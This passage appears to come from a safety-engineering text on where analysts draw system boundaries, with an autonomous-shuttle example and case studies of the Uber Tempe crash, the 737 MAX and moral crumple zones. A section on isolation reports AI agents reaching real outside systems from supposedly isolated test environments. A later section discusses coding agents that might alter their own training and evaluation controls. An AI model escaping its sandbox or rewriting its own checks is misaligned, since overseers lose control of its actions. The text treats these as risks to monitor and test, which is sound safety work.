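Figures also need definitions. The SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo counts 1,593 stops by a fleet of 829 cars in the area. The SFCTA appears to have counted stops as cars. Waymo also points out that the regulator's definition of a stop can include a car waiting in ordinary traffic.

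Carlucci and colleagues propose two levels of disclosure for AI developers. The public would see aggregated or redacted figures, and a designated auditor would see the full data in confidence, because details of monitoring gaps could help an attacker. The shuttle company needs less secrecy because a rival or a vandal could do little with its waiting times. It could publish monthly totals and give the town's auditor the underlying records. The permit could also require the company to tell the duty officer within an hour whenever an indicator reaches the value for restricting use, so that the town does not first learn of a problem from an ambulance crew.

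## Checking whether the boundary was drawn in the wrong place

The shuttle company's indicators cover only what its analysts thought to include. If a danger comes from outside the system boundary, every indicator can stay within its limits until an accident happens. The company therefore needs a way to notice that it drew the boundary in the wrong place, preferably before anyone gets hurt.

### What each method takes as given

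Analysts hold something fixed whenever they use one of these methods. In a hazard analysis, they examine only the commands of the people and machines on their diagram. Designers can divide only the tasks they know about. A time budget is valid for one set of surroundings, and a test result applies to operators like those tested.

| Method | What it takes as given | How this can fail | Sign of failure |
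|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A stable list of controllers | Police officers receive a phone app that can halt a shuttle, and nobody adds them to the control structure | The log contains commands from a sender who is not on the diagram |
| Function allocation | A known list of tasks | Operators start calming anxious passengers over the intercom | Operators are busier than their listed tasks can explain |
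| Time budget | A known environment | Builders put up a fence that hides the pavement | Shuttles detect more people at short range |
| Tests with people | Operators like those who will serve | Recruits who have never guided a shuttle past ordinary lorries replace the original staff | Recruits do worse in drills than the original staff did after the same time in the job |

A shuttle can meet its requirement and still hit someone the builders' fence had hidden. It must stop within 20 metres after a person comes into view, and it does so every time on the test track, which has no fence. It may use about 9 of the 20 metres to detect the person and react. If the fence hides people until they are 15 metres away, less than 6 metres remain for braking, and the shuttle hits them at about 5.5 metres per second.

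Most of these signs are in records the company already keeps, but somebody has to search them for events that do not fit the model. For example, an analyst who only counts late answers will not notice a command from an unknown sender.

### Tempe: a driver whom nobody supervised

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change, it discarded her earlier positions,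 so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, in case of a false alarm, and the system gave the driver no alert when that second began. By a rough calculation, the car was then 22 metres from the woman and needed 21 metres to stop under full braking. A driver who waited for the system to act would have had about a tenth of a second to respond. Safety therefore depended on the driver noticing the danger earlier and without help. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to do so. This driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

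Uber's plan for emergencies relied on an attentive driver but did little to keep the driver attentive. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each vehicle from two people to one, which allowed it to test more vehicles. The remaining driver also had to label unusual events on a tablet. Other developers, such as Cruise, used two safety drivers (Fortune, 2019).

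If analysts had widened the system boundary to include the supervisors and the staffing decision, their control structure would have shown supervisors giving instructions to drivers but getting almost no feedback from them. That gap leads to a requirement: "While the automated system is driving, the company shall detect a driver who looks away from the road for more than two seconds, and alert both the driver and a supervisor."

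The alarm's delay matters because the driver last looked down about six seconds before impact. An alarm after two seconds would have sounded with four seconds left, while one after four seconds would have given her less than a second to react before she had to brake fully. Alarms earlier in the trip might also have changed her behaviour, since she had spent nearly a third of it looking down. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when a driver looks away for several seconds, and it put a second person back in each vehicle.

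Extending the boundary to include Arizona adds a requirement that developers show how they will deal with inattentive drivers before they test on public roads. The NTSB recommended this to the state, which had no such approval process.

Anyone who redraws a boundary after an accident already knows which way to move it. To allow for this, analysts can ask what evidence from before the accident would have led someone to each new requirement. In the Uber case, there was plenty of such evidence. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy, although it checked infrequently and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Research on vigilance had also been available for decades.

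Closer supervision would not have taken much time. Uber had 254 drivers and 16 supervisors in Tempe. Watching five minutes of video from every driver each week would have taken about 21 hours, or 80 minutes per supervisor. If a driver regularly spent a third of the time looking down, a supervisor would probably have noticed in five minutes of video.

A wider boundary would not have revealed every fault. The software discarded a person's earlier positions, a defect inside the vehicle that engineers could have found by testing the vehicle alone. But an analyst who compared Uber's driver training course with the software's assumptions could have found a related mismatch between two parts of the company. Trainers used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for people who cross outside a crossing, whom drivers met routinely, but the software could not treat crossing there as a pedestrian's likely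 goal.

### The 737 MAX: pilots without the other alarms

The safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX included the pilots but left out much of what they would see and hear. Two of the aircraft crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. One false reading could activate it. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

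According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise such a movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately relieve the forces on the controls and follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed such assumptions. Partly because of them, Boeing classified the hazard as "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict the safety requirements are, so Boeing's optimism about the pilots lowered the requirements that the aircraft itself had to meet.

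Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but it triggered the nose-down movement directly instead of simulating the false sensor reading. On the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first while the nose kept dropping. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

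NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would", according to the Flight Safety Foundation. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that he stressed the board had not analysed the accident pilots' actions. The board's findings also rest on preliminary information. They show that the assessment omitted something important, but not how much each cause contributed to the crashes.

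Boeing had in effect drawn the boundary around one movement of the aircraft and the pilot's response to it. If the analysts had started from the sensor and included everything that a false reading affects, they would have needed a requirement such as "When one sensor gives a false high reading, and with all the alerts that follow, 95 per cent of crews shall stop the nose-down movement before the aircraft loses a set amount of height." As with the shuttle operators, supporting that figure would require a test in which all 59 crews succeeded. If too many crews failed, engineers would have to change the aircraft so that one false reading could not push the nose down repeatedly.

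The choice of test pilots also matters. Clint Balog, who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told the Daily Herald that some pilots stay focused through almost any number of warnings. If a manufacturer happened to test only such pilots, it would learn little about how other pilots respond to warnings.

Some of the evidence for this requirement predates the failure, so it doesn't rely on hindsight. In 1996, an FAA team warned that the many alerts accompanying a major failure could make it hard for a crew to identify the primary one. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry found that the methods for predicting human responses to failures needed improvement. FAA rules also required alerts to be intelligible when several occur together. An analyst could have included the other alerts without knowing that this particular sensor would fail on this particular aircraft, which nobody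 could have learned from those documents.

A further sign appeared on the last flight before the Lion Air accident, when the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. After several automatic trim movements, the captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, found that the problem returned, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew landed safely, but they had not responded in the way Boeing assumed, so the landing was not proof that pilots could cope. An organisation that investigates only bad outcomes will miss such evidence.

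Boeing had also reviewed its assessment after a major change, the 2016 extension of MCAS to lower speeds. Pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator and the classification stayed the same, but a review that only repeats the original test cannot correct the boundary.

### The moral crumple zone

A badly drawn boundary can also turn operators into "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for machines they could barely control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares them to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver, except that blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

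Elish traces one version of the problem to how authorities certify aircraft autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The certificate does not cover the interaction between them during the handover. If an accident begins during the handover, the autopilot has still met its standard, so by that standard only the pilot can have failed.

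Her main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the sensor reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the correct response, the warning started again. American news reports still concentrated on the pilots' confusion.

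Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the timing mattered, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault. The technicians also could not have seen the fault. An operator is more exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and public.

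In Tempe, attention soon moved to the safety driver, and the police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault. The driver fits Elish's concept only in part. She chose to watch a show, and an attentive driver could probably have prevented the collision, so she had more control than a pilot with a misleading warning. But Uber gave one person a job that people are known to do badly and hardly checked whether she was doing it, and her responsibility does not reduce the company's. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and said that the company's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of protection against complacency contributed.

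Investigators can ask whether another trained person in the same job would probably have failed too. The 18 earlier phone violations suggest that some would have. For the shuttles, investigators could answer this only with a record of the whole control room, not just a log of the vehicle involved.

### Isolation is a claim to test

Test environments have boundaries too. Engineers often test a system in isolation so that its mistakes cannot affect anyone, and then leave the outside world out of their analysis. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that AI agents had reached real outside systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. Engineers therefore have to test whether the environment is actually isolated.

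The shuttle company's trainees use the same type of console as its operators, and everyone assumes that a command from the training simulator cannot reach a real vehicle. To test this, engineers could secure a shuttle in the depot, send every command from the simulator, and check that none reaches it. They should repeat the test after any change to the network, and the real fleet should raise an alarm if it ever receives a command from a training console.

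A successful isolation test rules out only the connections the testers tried. This may be enough for a simulator, which does not look for a way out. It is much weaker evidence for an AI agent that explores its surroundings in pursuit of a goal, because the agent may try something no tester considered. People who test such agents should therefore prepare for isolation to fail. They need monitoring outside the test environment, someone on duty with the authority to stop the test, and a list of whom to warn. The hazard analysis should also include the organisations that an escaped agent might affect, even though they have no part in the test.

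### Systems that learn, interact or change their own controls

Suppose the company retrains the shuttles' software every month on recordings of what operators approved. Some operators have got used to letting shuttles pass the bakery van without watching the replay. The software, trained on those approvals, will treat these unchecked passes as correct, and the operators will have helped design the next version without knowing it. The analysts should then include the selection of recordings inside the system boundary, and someone should check a sample of the recordings before the company trains on them.

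Learning can also create feedback between the system and its environment. If car drivers discover that shuttles always give way, they cut in more often. Software trained on those encounters may brake earlier, which encourages drivers to cut in even more. The company could detect this by comparing how much space drivers leave in front of the shuttles from one software version to the next.

When systems belong to different organisations, the connection between them can fall outside everybody's analysis, as it did with the car in Tempe. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its emergency braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact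 speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. By the time Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, engineers from the two companies had solved both problems.

The shuttle company could have a similar problem with another firm's delivery robots. Even if each firm had tested its own machine thoroughly, a shuttle and a robot might each give way at a narrow gap until both request help, and then both operators might send their machines forward. If three firms on the same streets each release an update every month, there are 36 updates a year, and each firm knows the details of only 12. No firm can give orders to the others, so the town would have to require joint tests, advance notice of updates and a rule about who goes first.

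The hardest case is a system that can alter its own controls. A control structure separates the controller from what it controls, and this separation disappears if the system can rewrite the rules that limit it. The coding agents that Carlucci and colleagues studied may be such systems, since they could change how the developer trains and evaluates them.

A milder form could occur in the shuttles if the software adjusts how certain it must be before passing an obstacle without help, and engineers reward it for making fewer requests for help. Requests might fall by half and waiting times might look excellent, either because the shuttles have become better at judging gaps or because they have become less cautious. If near misses per obstacle rise while requests fall, lower caution is the more likely explanation.

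The company can let the software propose a new threshold but require a person to approve it. It should store the threshold and the record of who approved it where the software cannot change them. The arrangement depends on this isolation, so engineers have to test it as well.

### Whether a fixed boundary still makes sense

Engineers need to fix a boundary even if the system and its surroundings keep changing, because a test result has to refer to a particular version in particular conditions. Alexander and colleagues conclude that practical limits will always leave some things outside the system, where analysts can represent them only in a simple way. It makes sense to fix the boundary for one version and a limited period, and to state which events end that period.

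This works less well for software that learns continuously, since it never has a finished version. The company could freeze the software between reviews, or let one part learn while a fixed part enforces the speed cap and brakes for people. With the second option, the tests would support claims about the fixed part only. If the company does neither, it has little basis for saying that last month's tests apply to today's shuttle.

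A company might also move the boundary after an accident to avoid blame, by claiming that the failed part was never within its system. It should therefore record each boundary in advance, with the reasons for it, and keep the old versions. Responsibilities should change less often than the analysis does. When a task moves from one organisation to another, the old owner should remain responsible for it until the new one has accepted it in writing.

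### When the boundary is too wide

Widening the system boundary after every accident would be a mistake. Many factors contributed to the accident in Tempe or might have prevented it. The pedestrian had taken drugs and crossed where signs prohibited it. A decorative brick path on the central reservation looked like a walkway, and the city later replaced it with rocks. Federal regulators had no safety standards for automated driving. If investigators include all of these factors in one system and conclude that "the system failed", no one in particular is responsible for making changes.

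The NTSB investigated widely but still assigned specific duties by addressing each of its six recommendations to a named recipient: two to the federal regulator, two to Arizona, one to the association of state vehicle authorities and one to Uber.

Testing also becomes impossible if the system is too large. Six elements with three possible conditions each have 3⁶ = 729 combinations, which a simulator could work through, but 20 such elements have about 3.5 billion. A more detailed computer model does not necessarily help. Alexander and colleagues warn that programmers can easily build a model too complex for anyone to understand, and that attractive graphics may persuade a non-technical audience that it is accurate.

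Carlucci and colleagues drew the system boundary at the edge of the AI developer's organisation because they thought that mixing harm to the developer with harm to society would make the analysis "too diffuse" to yield useful requirements. This division of work is reasonable only if somebody else analyses the harm to society. Otherwise the developer will have a precise account of its own losses while people outside it bear risks that no one has examined.

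A practical rule is to add an element to the system only if doing so creates a requirement that a named person can meet and a tester can check. Everything else belongs in the team's record of assumptions. Some important effects will fail this test because nobody yet knows how to measure them. The company should report those to the town or the regulator, who may be able to study them across several operators.

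### A boundary review for each major change

The company can hold a boundary review before any change in the software, staffing, route, suppliers or the number of shuttles that could affect human control, and after any event that surprised the people involved. Half a day is probably enough for most changes. The group should include an operator, an engineer, someone from outside the company and at least one person who did not help to draw the existing boundary. They answer eight questions:

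1. Who or what can now give commands to the system, or change its rules, that could not do so before?
2. Which tasks have people taken on, given up or combined?
3. What has changed in the surroundings, including other organisations' systems?
4. Do today's operators resemble those in the tests, and did the tests include everything that operators would see and hear at once?
5. Which claims of isolation does safety depend on, and who last tried to disprove them?
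6. Which people does safety depend on, and how does the company know that they are able to do their part?
7. If there were an accident tomorrow, whom would people blame, and could that person have prevented it?
8. What can the group remove from the analysis because nobody can test it or act on it?

Each answer should lead to a new requirement, a recorded assumption or a written reason for changing nothing. Changes are made only after the group has finished.

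For the phone app that lets police officers halt a shuttle, the first question leads the group to add the officers to the control structure. The group then examines their "stop" command as it did the operators'. An officer who cannot see the whole street might halt a shuttle on the level crossing. Under the existing rule, only the sender or a supervisor may lift a "stop", and the supervisor would not know why the officer had sent it. The group therefore asks that, before the police receive the app, it be changed to warn the officer when a shuttle is on the crossing and to open a voice line to the control room with every command.
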